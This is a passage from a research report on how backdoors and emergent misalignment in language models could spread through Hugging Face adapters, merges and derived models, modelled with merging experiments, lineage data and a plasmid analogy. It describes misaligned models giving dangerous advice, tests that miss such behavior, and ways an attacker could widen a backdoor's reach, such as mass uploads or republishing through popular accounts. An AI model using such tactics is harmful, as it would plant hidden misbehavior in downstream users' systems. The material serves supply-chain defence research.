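There is evidence for both views. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious. The other 75% could have legitimate or harmful uses. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, a capable open model, wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request in a separate test after its safeguards were removed. Weidmann fairly describes the change to the model, but Woodward's objection becomes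 stronger as models become more capable.

Hugging Face forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but the rule doesn't automatically cover a model that never refuses requests. In October 2026 the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised offensive hacking. The same account still offered another version that had no safeguards, and the company didn't explain to Stokel-Walker how it decides which models break the rule.

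A person who uses an application or a merge built on an uncensored model may not know that the model is uncensored, unlike anyone who picks the model from its own page.

### When one parent of a merge is unsafe

In a 2024 paper subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud and colleagues warned that common merging methods pass on a parent model's misalignment along with its skills. Later results are more mixed and depend on what the other parents are like.

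Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, took adapters that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical or financial advice. They merged the medical adapter with either the financial one or a benign adapter scaled to the same size. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained. When both adapters in a merge were misaligned, 100% would mean the weighted average of their separate rates.

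| Partner's share of the merge | Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | Qwen2.5-14B, benign partner | Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner | Llama-3.1-8B, benign partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 20% | 91% | 62% | 86% | 45% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 40% | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |

Averaging with a benign adapter almost eliminated the misalignment, while averaging with another misaligned one preserved it. Simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose both bad adapters contain the same change S, which causes the broad misalignment, plus separate changes M and F for medicine and finance. Their average is

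½(S + M) + ½(S + F) = S + ½M + ½F

The shared part keeps its full strength, and only the parts that differ are halved. Real adapters don't divide this neatly, but the results follow the same pattern.

A disposition shared by several adapters could survive repeated merging better than a backdoor that only one adapter contains. Even without a coordinated attack, if several people independently trained adapters on poor advice, merging those adapters would preserve the tendency they had in common. If most of the adapters were sound, merging should dilute the bad one's effect.

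Dilution can also give false reassurance, because the broad misalignment fades faster than the narrow behavior. When the benign adapter made up 40% of the Qwen merge, the model kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. Someone who tested the merge only with general questions might conclude that it was safe, even though it could still give patients dangerous answers.

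How much misalignment survived depended on both the merging method and the partner. With a benign partner at 10% of the merge, a plain average on Qwen kept 85% of the broad misalignment. TIES kept 48%, but it also removed more of the narrow behavior. One benign adapter for document retrieval, merged at its natural size, removed both the broad and the narrow misconduct at a share of only 10%.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged safety-trained versions of Gemma and Qwen with the base models they came from, which had no such training. Scores for avoiding toxic text fell to roughly the base models' level, but scores for hazardous knowledge stayed about the same. The paper argues that such a merge is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. That argument does not apply when one parent is less safe than the base model, as an adapter trained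 on harmful advice can be.

Safety training can also override other training when models are merged. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, merged a small Gemma model trained to refuse disguised harmful requests with one trained to judge how harmful a request was. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of the disguised requests, but classified the harm correctly at most 13% of the time. Refusal training had changed the weights more, and some merging methods favor larger changes. A merged model can thus look cautious because it refuses often, even though it can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

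An attacker who designs the parent models can cause far more harm than these accidents. In experiments by Li and colleagues, merges of specially altered models gave harmful answers to 72% to 85% of harmful requests, compared with 2% to 24% for merges of the unaltered versions. However, some altered parents were already noticeably less safe before merging.

None of these experiments merged an abliterated model with an intact one, so it is unclear how well refusals recover when hobbyists merge uncensored models.

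### Is a disposition easier to notice than a backdoor?

It usually is, because a tester doesn't have to guess a trigger. If a share q of a model's answers is visibly misaligned, and the answers are independent of each other, the chance that n answers all look normal is

(1 − q)ⁿ

At the original 4.7% rate for the open coding model, a user who tried ten questions would see nothing wrong 62% of the time. The user would need to ask 63 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer. At the 34.5% rate for the financial model, ten questions would almost always be enough to see one. For a backdoor with an unknown trigger, asking more ordinary questions might never reveal the behavior.

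This calculation assumes that the tester recognizes a bad answer. Advice to electrocute yourself is easy to recognize, but detecting a rise in deception from 50% to 55% would take about 1,600 answers each from the adapted model and the base model, by the usual statistical standard. An attacker who wanted the disposition to last would choose one this mild.

Standard tests can also miss misalignment because they use the wrong questions. Domingues and colleagues scored all their adapters on the eight questions from the original study. On average across the eight models, the insecure-code adapters had a misalignment rate of zero, although discrimination had shifted by 0.18. One set of adapters trained on wrong math answers also scored zero, despite a shift of 0.31 in deception. Rao and colleagues saw no strong sign of misalignment on a standard test of harmful requests, because their models misbehaved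 mainly in reply to innocent questions.

A disposition can have a trigger that nobody designed, so it is not always clearly distinct from a backdoor. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which some treatments for emergent misalignment only hid it. The models passed the usual tests but misbehaved when the context resembled their training data. The student that showed its preference for wolves only under its familiar system prompt is a milder example.

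Inspecting an adapter's weights may help detect some traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports identifying a student model's subliminally acquired traits from its LoRA weights alone, without the training data.

An adapter's author may not know that it has a misaligned disposition. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment with training data whose individual examples look harmless, including unusual aesthetic preferences and crude toilet humor. An honest person could train such an adapter, test it on its advertised task, find nothing wrong and upload it. Checks on the uploader's identity or intent would not catch the problem, and the uploader would not know to mention it in the model card.

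How often this happens on the hubs is unknown, because none of these teams tested a broad sample of ordinary public adapters. The near-zero shifts in Domingues and colleagues' controls suggest that adapters trained on sound answers seldom become broadly misaligned. Broad misalignment is more likely in adapters trained on unchecked advice or on another model's output.

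## How are models on a hub related, and how far could one upload reach?

Most uploads on Hugging Face have no recorded derivatives, but a few have thousands, so how far a hidden behavior could spread depends heavily on which upload contains it.

### Family trees built from labels

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg mapped these relationships using the metadata of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They used the site's base-model tags to link each parent to its children. A family is all the models connected by these links. It forms a simple tree unless it includes merges, which have more than one parent.

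A larger count comes from Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*. They started with the 2,556,240 models that Hugging Face listed on 3 February 2026 and found 653,042 derivatives with a usable link to a parent:

| Kind of derivative | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 270,177 | 41.4% |
| Fine-tunes | 243,502 | 37.3% |
| Quantized versions | 124,908 | 19.1% |
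| Merges | 14,455 | 2.2% |

Merges are a small share of uploads, but Crisostomi estimates that they make up about 30% of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which implies that they are common among models whose developers are competing for attention. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that descendants of merged language models had 30% more downloads, on average, than descendants of unmerged models with the same parent.

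Laufer and colleagues then measured how similar related models are. They compared the text of the models' metadata, such as license, language and task, giving more weight to rare terms, and repeated the comparison on model cards. Siblings were more similar to each other than to their parent. If each child differed from its parent by random changes, the reverse should be true, because two sets of changes would separate siblings and only one would separate a child from its parent.

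Researchers concluded that derivative models tend to change in the same direction. For example, derivatives often list fewer languages than their parents, and their model cards are about half as long. About 30% of derivatives have cards labeled as automatically generated, so unrelated users of the same fine-tuning software may have similar model pages.

This comparison did not include the weights, where a learned behavior would be stored and where the pattern is usually reversed. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Witness Overlap* that separate fine-tunes of one parent typically change its weights in nearly perpendicular directions. If two such changes are the same size, the siblings are about 1.4 times as far from each other as from their parent. So two siblings with similar pages need not share a hidden behavior, unless their parent already had it.

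### Broad families and long chains

A family of 100 models can have different shapes. If one model has 99 children, a behavior in the parent can reach all of them in a single step, but a behavior in one child goes no further. If each model descends from the one before it, a behavior that starts near the beginning of the chain has to persist through dozens of rounds of modification to reach the last model.

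Researchers who study how things spread online measure this difference with structural virality, the average number of steps between two members of a family. It is 1.98 for the family with 99 children and 33.7 for the chain. Laufer and colleagues found low values for many families on Hugging Face, which means most spread outward from one source. Yet some models were nearly 40 generations deep. For this measurement, they kept only the first parent listed for each merge.

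In their counts, long chains of fine-tuned models are uncommon. Of 191,072 models with a recorded parent, 40,922 (21%) also had a recorded grandparent, and 10,965 (6%) had a recorded great-grandparent. These counts leave out adapters, quantized versions and merges.

Language models form longer chains of derived models than image models do. Horwitz and colleagues examined more than 314,000 models and found that over 96% of the vision models were one step from the original base model, compared with 55% of the language models. More than 5% of the language models were at least five steps away. So an attacker targeting image generators could not rely on a long chain of derived models, and an upload would mostly reach people who use it directly.

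Repeated merging produces some of the longer chains. *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) follows two such chains in the family of yamshadow experiment 28-7B, a high-scoring merge descended from Mistral-7B. Scores rose quickly at first, then leveled off as the models became more alike, which the researchers compare to inbreeding.

If several of these related models shared a hidden behavior, it might also survive further merging, as the misalignment shared by Zhou and Rodolà's adapters did. Nobody has tested this on the yamshadow family.

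### One family over five generations

IBM's Granite 3.1 language model had a family of 147 models when Laufer and colleagues collected their data. The base model had 18 children: five fine-tunes and 13 quantized versions. None of the quantized versions had children, but two of the fine-tunes did, and one had far more than the other. Its branch continued to divide, and the whole tree spanned five generations.

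The remaining 128 models all descended from those two fine-tunes. A behavior planted in IBM's base model would have been present at the start of every line of descent. One planted in the fine-tune with more descendants could have reached a large branch of the family. One planted in any of the 13 quantized versions would, as far as the records show, have reached only the people who downloaded that version.

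A family can also cross between organizations within a few steps. In an example from Wei and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B is the parent of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. An account called bartowski published a GGUF version of the Instruct model. Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B descends from both the Instruct model and an image model from Google, so anyone who runs Eagle relies on work from at least three companies.

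### A few models get most of the reuse

A few models have very large numbers of children. Wei and colleagues report that the number of models with k children is roughly proportional to k^−1.92 for k ≥ 5, so models with twice as many children are almost four times rarer. The largest connected group contained 299,490 models, or 43.7% of the network.

Only 29,286 (about 4.5%) of the derivatives that Wei and colleagues found had recorded derivatives of their own. Horwitz and colleagues found an even smaller share among quantized versions, 99.41% of which had none. People who want to modify a model usually start from the uncompressed weights.

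Even a derivative that does have children seldom replaces its parent as the model others build on. Wei and colleagues measured this over the 90 days after each derivative's release, with the score

(X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

X is the number of new models built on the derivative but not its parent, Y the number built on both, and Z the number built on the parent but not the derivative. A score of 1 means everyone switched to the derivative, and −1 means nobody did. The average score was −0.53. For a derivative where no new models were built on both, that would mean about three built on the parent for each one built on the derivative. Adapters scored lowest of the four kinds, so a malicious adapter is unlikely to become the starting point for a large family of models.

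Base models gain and lose popularity. The ten largest families that Laufer and colleagues tracked grew slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, found that Meta's Llama models accounted for 44% of new derivatives in August 2024 but only 11% in February 2026. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. An adapter's audience probably stops growing when developers move to another base model.

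Downloads are just as concentrated. *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers the site's download history from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download of a model per user per day. Over that period, 2,875 different models ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. They were about 0.15% of the models on the site but accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, while about a million of the least downloaded models together accounted for 2.4%.

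An unknown uploader will therefore usually reach few people, but may reach many more if a well-known account repackages the upload. LM Studio's community account had 16.4% of the downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed uncensored models that 10a Labs counted. The busiest, mradermacher, takes public requests and uses a partly automated process. An attacker might get such an account to publish a compressed copy of a backdoored model by requesting one.

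The download count on a model's own page can therefore greatly understate its reach. Horwitz and colleagues found that for half of the models with descendants, the descendants had more total downloads than the model itself, and they propose adding the two figures. For a hidden behavior, the sum is closer to an upper limit on the recorded downloads affected, because some descendants may have lost the behavior through merging or further training. Modeling the spread requires both the number of descendants and the chance that the behavior survives each step.

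### Parents that nobody declared

All these family trees are incomplete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 29.6% of 1,922,385 models had a base-model tag. Some of the others are original models, but many are probably derivatives whose uploaders left the field empty. In addition, 1,612 of the 33,870 parent models that Horwitz and colleagues identified were no longer on the site. The loss of one, a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, left 3,038 broken links.

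Sometimes a model's parent is known but the kind of derivative isn't. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) trained a program to infer the missing label from a model's configuration file and tags, which raised the number of chains they could trace from 31,795 to 131,788. Many of the missing steps were fine-tunes, and many merges that had seemed to stand alone were part of longer chains. The program's labels are predictions, so some of these chains will contain errors.

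Finding an undeclared parent usually requires examining the weights. Horwitz and colleagues looked for models with similar weights and used upload dates to decide which came first, since 99.73% of known parents were older than their children. They assumed that exact duplicates and quantized versions had no children. In three real model families, they identified parents with 79% to 85% accuracy.

*Witness Overlap* describes a way to tell a parent model from its child without dates, by comparing both with a third model from the same family. The directions from the parent to its two children are nearly perpendicular. The directions from one child to the parent and to the other child are similar, because both involve reversing the first child's training. If the two children's changes from the parent are equal in size and exactly perpendicular, the angle is 90 degrees at the parent and 45 degrees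 at each child. The model with the wider angle is therefore probably the parent.

*Witness Overlap* reports that this test picked the right parent in 95.3% of decisions across 176 language models from 16 families. The researchers already knew which models belonged to each family and took the declared parents as the correct answers. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how well the test works on families in which uploaders have given false information.

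Some companies keep a model's weights private and offer it only through an online service. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) inferred models' parentage from the probabilities that models assign to given texts. Training on a text raises the probability the model assigns to it, and later descendants keep part of that increase. Given the actual training examples, the method found the right parent 74% of the time on 25 small family trees of models the team built. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time in a tree of seven models.

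Merges remain the hardest relationships to trace. Ogawa and colleagues left them out, and Horwitz and colleagues relied on merging software to list the parent models where it could. This gap matters because a merge can carry a behavior from one branch of a model family to another. The gap also limits how much lineage records could help with a recall.

### From downloads to deployments

Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. Lambert and Brand explain that Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files. A company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people. Automated tests may also download the same small model repeatedly without anyone reading its answers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose tests download an old Meta model called OPT-125M.

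OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to many models. In January 2026, DeepSeek and Xiaomi led among open models on OpenRouter, with 31.1% and 27.2% of the text processed, although Qwen had by far the most downloads on Hugging Face. The OpenRouter figures cover only its own customers, and Lambert and Brand had data only for each month's ten most used open models. They found that the broad trends in the two sources agreed.

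The closest look at what happens after the download comes from Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*. They followed 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI had flagged as unsafe and searched for them in public code, software packages, derivatives and Spaces:

| Where the model appeared | Flagged models found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories |
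| Apps on Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |
| Recorded derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Repositories that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |

The flagged models show how people reuse models that carry a public warning, although the flags are for unsafe files and tampered model designs rather than learned misbehavior. Flagged models appeared in people's code about 28 times as often as they had a recorded derivative. The 419 derivatives had 22,963 downloads in total, while one flagged model, a sentiment classifier called distilbert-student, had more than 655,000.

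That classifier also appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces apps, and 24 other models were fine-tuned from it. Nguyen and colleagues found no sign in the recurring code patterns they extracted that developers checked where a flagged model came from. But a model's name in public code doesn't prove that anyone runs the program, and the flagged model with the most references was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for software tests.

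Convenience seems to matter more than the number of uploads. 10a Labs found that 30% of the applications built on uncensored models used one family, Dolphin, mainly because Ollama users could install it with a single command. Ollama appeared in the instructions of 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in only 14%. An attacker's model could reach more users by becoming a default choice in a popular program than by having many descendants that nobody runs.

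For most uploads, nobody can say how many working systems contain them, because public data leave out much of what happens after a download. A company can merge a downloaded adapter into its own model and never publish the result. A hobbyist can share a file with friends or run it offline for years after the original is gone. The family trees may also not show that one model was trained on another's answers.

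## Does horizontal gene transfer describe how behaviors would spread?

Horizontal gene transfer is a good model for why a hidden behavior might persist on a hub, but not for how fast it would spread. In bacteria, a trait that doesn't benefit its carriers can last if it travels with something useful or reaches new carriers faster than it disappears from old ones. But bacteria exchange genes on their own, whereas an adapter spreads only when a person downloads, merges or republishes it.

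### How bacteria pass on plasmids

A bacterium inherits most of its genes from its parent cell, but it can also receive genes from a neighbor. These genes often travel on a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that is separate from the main chromosome and replicates inside the cell. In conjugation, a bacterium attaches to a neighbor by a thread called a pilus and passes it a copy of the plasmid. The donor keeps its own copy, so both cells then carry the plasmid. Many biologists consider plasmids mainly responsible for the spread of antibiotic resistance among disease-causing bacteria, according to *Mathematical Models of Plasmid Population Dynamics* (Hernández-Beltrán, San Millán and colleagues, 2021).

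Carrying a plasmid usually slows a bacterium's growth, because copying extra DNA and making extra proteins takes energy. A dividing cell can also fail to pass the plasmid to one of its daughters. If the cell has n copies and each goes to either daughter at random, the chance that one daughter gets none is 2^(1−n), or 1 in 16 for five copies and about 1 in 524,000 for twenty.

A plasmid that brings no benefit should therefore die out as cells without it outgrow the carriers. Even a beneficial plasmid seems bound to disappear, because the useful gene could move into the bacterium's chromosome, making the rest of the plasmid unnecessary. Biologists call this the plasmid paradox.

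### When a costly plasmid persists

Stewart and Levin (1977), in *The Population Biology of Bacterial Plasmids*, worked out when transfer between neighbors can make up for these losses. Their bacteria live in a vessel that fresh food enters and old culture leaves at the same steady rate. A rare plasmid can establish itself there if

γN > αw + τ

N is the density of cells without the plasmid, and γ measures how readily the plasmid passes between cells. The plasmid slows growth by a fraction α, the vessel's contents flow out at rate w, and carriers lose the plasmid at rate τ.

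The condition comes from comparing the carriers' gains with their losses. Before the plasmid arrives, the population is steady, so the cells must grow at rate w to replace those that wash out. Carriers grow at only (1 − α)w, which is αw too slow to replace themselves, and they lose a further τ when daughter cells fail to inherit the plasmid. Each carrier produces γN new carriers per hour by conjugation. Levin (2010) applies realistic figures to this condition in *Nasty Viruses, Costly Plasmids, Population Dynamics*. With a 5% reduction in growth, a flow of 0.2 per hour and a loss rate of 0.001 per hour, the losses total 0.011 per hour. Each carrier then has to pass the plasmid to another cell only about once every 91 hours, although the cells divide roughly every three and a half hours.

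Stewart and Levin concluded that plasmids could persist under a broad range of conditions, even if carriers grew much more slowly than other cells. Other biologists doubted that real plasmids transfer fast enough to do so. Lopatkin, Meredith and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Persistence and reversal of plasmid-mediated antibiotic resistance*, using two versions of one plasmid that differed only in whether they could transfer. They mixed carriers and non-carriers in equal numbers, without antibiotics, and diluted the culture 10,000-fold every day.

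The plasmid version that couldn't transfer disappeared within two weeks. The other version took over the population, although cells without it grew about 2% faster. Its measured transfer rate was about 0.01 per hour, five times the threshold the team had calculated from a slightly stricter condition. Eight more plasmids also persisted for the two to three weeks of the experiment. Several of these did not harm their hosts or even helped them, but one persisted although cells without it grew about three times as fast.

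### How a harmful gene travels with a useful one

When a plasmid carries a gene for antibiotic resistance, using the antibiotic also selects for every other gene on the plasmid. Biologists call this co-selection. For example, if the plasmid also carries a gene that makes infections more severe, treating patients with the antibiotic kills bacteria that lack the plasmid, and the survivors carry both genes.

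A plasmid can also benefit from a host that is doing well for other reasons. Bergstrom, Lipsitch and Levin (2000), in *Natural selection, infectious transfer, and the existence conditions for bacterial plasmids*, showed that plasmids can persist by carrying genes back and forth between strains that need them only occasionally. Hernández-Beltrán and colleagues describe the related hitchhiking hypothesis, in which a plasmid persists by repeatedly moving into strains that are about to take over.

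Co-selection is the closer match to a malicious adapter. Users choose the adapter for its advertised skill and get the hidden behavior with it.

### Matching the parts

| In bacteria | On a hub |
|---|---|
| Plasmid | Adapter |
| Conjugation | Someone loads, merges or republishes the adapter |
| Host range: the species a plasmid can live in | The base models an adapter works on |
| Selective advantage | Improvement on the advertised task |
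| Fitness cost | Accuracy lost on other tasks |
| Loss at cell division | Loss of the behavior through merging or further training |
| Harmful gene beside a useful one | Hidden behavior in a useful adapter |

Adapters have a narrower host range than many plasmids. *Plasmid Costs Explain Plasmid Maintenance, Irrespective of the Nature of Compensatory Mutations* describes how plasmids move between species, although a plasmid that has adapted to one host may reduce the fitness of another. An adapter's matrices must be the right shape for the base model, and even an adapter that fits can do damage if it was made for a different model, as when one made for Llama 3 ruined a merge for Llama 3.1. Each base model on a hub therefore has its own largely separate population of adapters. When users switch to a new base model, they can't transfer an old adapter to it as a plasmid might transfer to a new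 host, though someone could train a new adapter on the old one's answers.

Fitness costs also work differently for adapters than for bacteria. A slow-growing bacterium leaves fewer descendants whether or not anything detects the slowness, but an adapter that loses two points on a test loses users only if somebody runs the test or notices worse answers. A well-made backdoor may therefore have almost no fitness cost. Setting α to zero in Stewart and Levin's condition leaves γN > τ, so the backdoor would persist if people passed it on faster than merging and retraining destroyed it. A clumsy backdoor that ruins a coding adapter would have a high fitness cost because users would soon abandon the adapter.

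Levin's 2010 paper used simulations to test whether bacteria benefit from CRISPR, an immune system that stores pieces of invaders' DNA and blocks anything that matches them. Immunity against deadly viruses helped the bacteria under broad conditions. Immunity against plasmids that were harmful but not deadly gave only a weak advantage, and under narrow conditions. Users of a backdoored adapter may likewise have little reason to protect themselves if the adapter works well for them and the backdoor mainly harms other people.

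The plasmid paradox has no close counterpart in adapter sharing. A bacterium can keep one useful gene and lose the rest of the plasmid, but someone who merges an adapter into a base model takes everything in it. Users can sometimes separate the skill from the hidden behavior, but they would first have to suspect that the behavior was there. In the early brand-name experiment, removing one part of a math adapter weakened the backdoor and left the math score unchanged.

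### Where the comparison fails

Unlike plasmids, adapters don't copy themselves, and an adapter's weights can't make anyone share it. Plasmids carry genes for their own replication, and many also carry genes for transfer, so natural selection can make them better at spreading. *The evolution of infectious transmission promotes the persistence of mcr-1 plasmids* describes a resistance plasmid that evolved to transfer more often and therefore persisted better, although it slowed its host more than the ancestral plasmid had. Some plasmids also carry genes for a long-lasting toxin and a short-lived antidote, so a daughter cell that fails to inherit the plasmid dies.

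Unlike adapters, some language models built by researchers can reproduce. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), each model writes out a program that builds another such model. Over three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring programs were exact copies. The rest contained copying errors, all of which prevented the offspring from working. When the researchers added text that the program never runs, a harmless error appeared there, and all 20 of the affected model's offspring inherited it. Such models have the ingredients of natural evolution without a person choosing each parent.

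Hu and colleagues compare repeated merging to breeding wheat. Breeding is a closer comparison than plasmid transfer because people on a hub choose which models to merge. Breeders select for visible traits and also pass on hidden ones. A bull whose daughters give a lot of milk may father thousands of calves before anyone discovers that he carries a genetic defect. A model near the top of a leaderboard could spread a hidden behavior in the same way. But human choice can also end a chain of merges, since people lose interest once merging closely related models stops improving their scores.

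Horizontal gene transfer and adapter sharing also differ in how carriers meet new hosts. In Stewart and Levin's condition, transfer depends on how often cells collide, so it slows when cells are sparse. A hub user can find any public file by searching, however few copies exist. One upload on the front page can reach thousands of people without spreading from user to user.

Finally, nobody can delete a plasmid from every bacterium in a hospital. A hub can delete its own copy of a file, but not the copies that people have already downloaded. An unused file also doesn't die out as an unsuccessful plasmid does. It can sit on a server for years without burdening anyone and still work when somebody finds it.

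### A branching model of spread

Since people do the copying, a simpler calculation suits hubs better than Stewart and Levin's equation. Call any upload with the hidden behavior a carrier. The average number of new carriers that each carrier gives rise to is

R = m · s · (1 − d)

Here m is the average number of derivatives that people make from a carrier if it stays online, s is the chance that a derivative keeps the behavior, and d is the chance that the hub removes the carrier before anyone copies it. R is the same kind of number that epidemiologists use for diseases. The number of carriers tends to grow if R is above 1, and every chain of derivatives eventually ends if R is below 1.

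As an invented example, suppose m = 3, s = 0.55 and the hub removes no carriers. R is then 1.65, and one carrier leads on average to about 12 new ones in the fifth generation and 150 in the tenth. If the hub removes half of all carriers in time, R falls to 0.825, and a chain contains on average 1/(1 − R), or about 5.7, uploads, including the first. Removing 40% of carriers in time would be enough to bring R below 1 in this example.

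The value of 0.55 is close to the average success rate that *LoRATK* found after a plain merge, but the two figures measure different things. The success rate in *LoRATK* is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works, not the share of merges that keep the backdoor.

### What uneven popularity changes

The average m hides how unevenly people reuse models. Two hubs could have the same R and very different outcomes:

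| Derivatives per carrier | Average m | R with s = 0.55, d = 0 | Chance the behavior dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every carrier has 3 | 3 | 1.65 | 15% |
| 1% of carriers have 300, the rest have none | 3 | 1.65 | 99.3% |

In the second case, an attacker who uploads one adapter will almost certainly fail. The rare adapter that becomes popular produces an average of 165 new carriers at once. If half of all carriers are removed early, chains still average 5.7 uploads, but 99.5% of them consist of the first upload alone, and the other 0.5% average more than 900 uploads.

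Real hubs look more like the second case. The flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues traced averaged only 0.025 recorded derivatives each, and four of them, with 100, 50, 32 and 24 derivatives, accounted for almost half of the total.

If the formula that Wei and colleagues fitted to derivative counts across Hugging Face holds throughout the range, models with 1,000 to 2,000 derivatives have about 20% more derivatives in total than models with 100 to 200. The largest families therefore strongly influence m, and a sample that misses them will underestimate it.

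An attacker can improve the odds that a hidden behavior spreads by uploading many adapters or getting a well-known account to republish one. The hub could defend against this by concentrating its checks on the few uploads that people copy most.

### What nobody has measured

No study has measured m, s or d for a hidden behavior on a hub. The closest figures for m suggest that 3 is far too high for a typical upload. Wei and colleagues' counts give an average of about 0.26 recorded derivatives per model. The true average is higher, because many uploaders don't list the parent and many new models have not yet had time to gain derivatives. But it can't be much above 1 at any one moment, because each derivative usually has only one parent and so is counted once.

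The branching model assumes the same m in every generation, which can mislead because the number of carriers can multiply in the first step and hardly grow after that. Among uncensored models, 10a Labs counted about 2.5 compressed copies and merges for each original, close to the invented value of 3, but most were compressed copies, which people almost never build on.

Laboratory results for s depend heavily on the merging method, and nobody knows how often hub users choose each one. Nguyen and colleagues observed inheritance of file formats. Of the 24 models fine-tuned from the flagged classifier distilbert-student, only four had moved to the safer Safetensors format. The other 20 kept the older format, which is itself a risk but isn't evidence of whether a learned behavior would persist.

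Estimating d would require knowing when people first copied each bad upload and when the hub removed it. Removal records alone aren't enough, because people may have copied a file on the first day even if the hub removed it after three.

### Gilestro's population genetics of AI models

The branching model covers the number of carriers but not how a behavior changes from one generation to the next. Giorgio Gilestro, a biologist at Imperial College London, applies population genetics to that question in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026). Gilestro treats training on another model's output as reproduction with one parent, and merging as reproduction with two or more.

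With one parent, the main process is drift, the loss of rare variants by chance. A child model learns from only a sample of what its parent can produce, and that sample may leave out the parent's rarest knowledge. Gilestro measures diversity as the chance that two randomly chosen examples differ. If the sample has n examples, diversity is multiplied on average by (1 − 1/n) each generation. He demonstrated the loss with a small image generator, training each generation on the previous one's images of handwritten digits. The number of kinds of digit, counting differences in stroke thickness, fell from 30 to one after 15 generations. When real images made up 10% of the training data, all 30 survived.

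In the simulation, the diversity that survived depended on the number of real examples rather than their share of the data. With k real examples in each generation, and many more from the parent, the population keeps about 2k/(2k + 1) of its original diversity. One real example per generation preserves two thirds and ten preserve 95%, whether the rest of the training set has hundreds of examples or millions.

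The same sampling argument applies to hidden behaviors. A backdoor that appears in one answer in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing among 1,000 answers, while a disposition that appears in one answer in 100 is almost certain to appear. So a model trained on the first model's answers might pick up a general disposition but usually wouldn't pick up a rarely triggered backdoor. Subliminal learning is an exception because the trait passes through answers that don't visibly contain it.

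With two parents, the outcome depends on how their traits combine. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin's theory, arguing that if offspring were an average of their parents, each cross would halve a rare trait until it vanished. Mendel's work later answered the objection by showing that genes are passed on whole or not at all. Gilestro argues that Jenkin's problem returns when models are averaged, because averaging weakens a skill that only one parent model has.

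He compared averaging with routing, which keeps the specialist models separate and sends each question to the right one. On hard tasks with a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the averaged model and the best single specialist both scored 0.41, while routing scored 0.50. On easier tasks, merges of three LoRA specialists scored 0.87, compared with 0.81 for the best parent. Merging can therefore improve overall performance even though it weakens each skill.

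Blending would lower s with every round of merging. Suppose each carrier has three derivatives, and the chance that a derivative keeps the backdoor is 90% in the first round, 40% in the second, 10% in the third and zero after that. The expected number of new carriers would be 2.7, then 3.2, then 1, then none. The whole chain would average about eight uploads, including the original, even though R in the first generation is 2.7. A backdoor built to survive merging, or a disposition that several parents share, would fade more slowly.

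Long chains of merges may also damage the models. Gilestro followed three lines of adapters for a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model over six generations. Each line learned one new skill per generation, and some lines also had to merge with another adapter from the same generation each time. The scores of lines that had to merge fell from 0.65 to 0.27, while lines that never merged finished at about 0.80. Lines that could reject a bad merge did almost as well as those that never merged, and by the last generation they rejected every merge. People who test their merges would probably stop merging too, which would limit how far a behavior could spread this way.

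Gilestro then found that some merges fail because the parent models have conflicting habits, rather than because their weights are far apart. He trained pairs of language models to handle ambiguous requests in opposite ways, such as sorting a list upward or downward when the user doesn't specify. Each parent scored 0.23 to 0.25 on these requests, but the merged models scored between 0.02 and 0.16. Models trained for up to 12 times as long on unrelated skills merged better than before.

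Across 39 pairs of adapters, the share of test questions on which the parents disagreed predicted the damage moderately well (correlation 0.45), while the similarity between their weight changes predicted almost none of it. Comparing answers this way would not reveal a backdoor, though, because a backdoored adapter and a clean one may agree on every ordinary question and disagree only when the trigger is present.

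| Idea from genetics | Counterpart in AI models | Did Gilestro test it in language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Training on another model's output loses rare knowledge | No, in simulation and small networks |
| Immigration | Adding real data preserves diversity | No, in simulation and small networks |
| Recombination | A merge can outperform all its parents | Yes, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights |
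| Reproductive isolation | Conflicting habits make merges fail | Yes |
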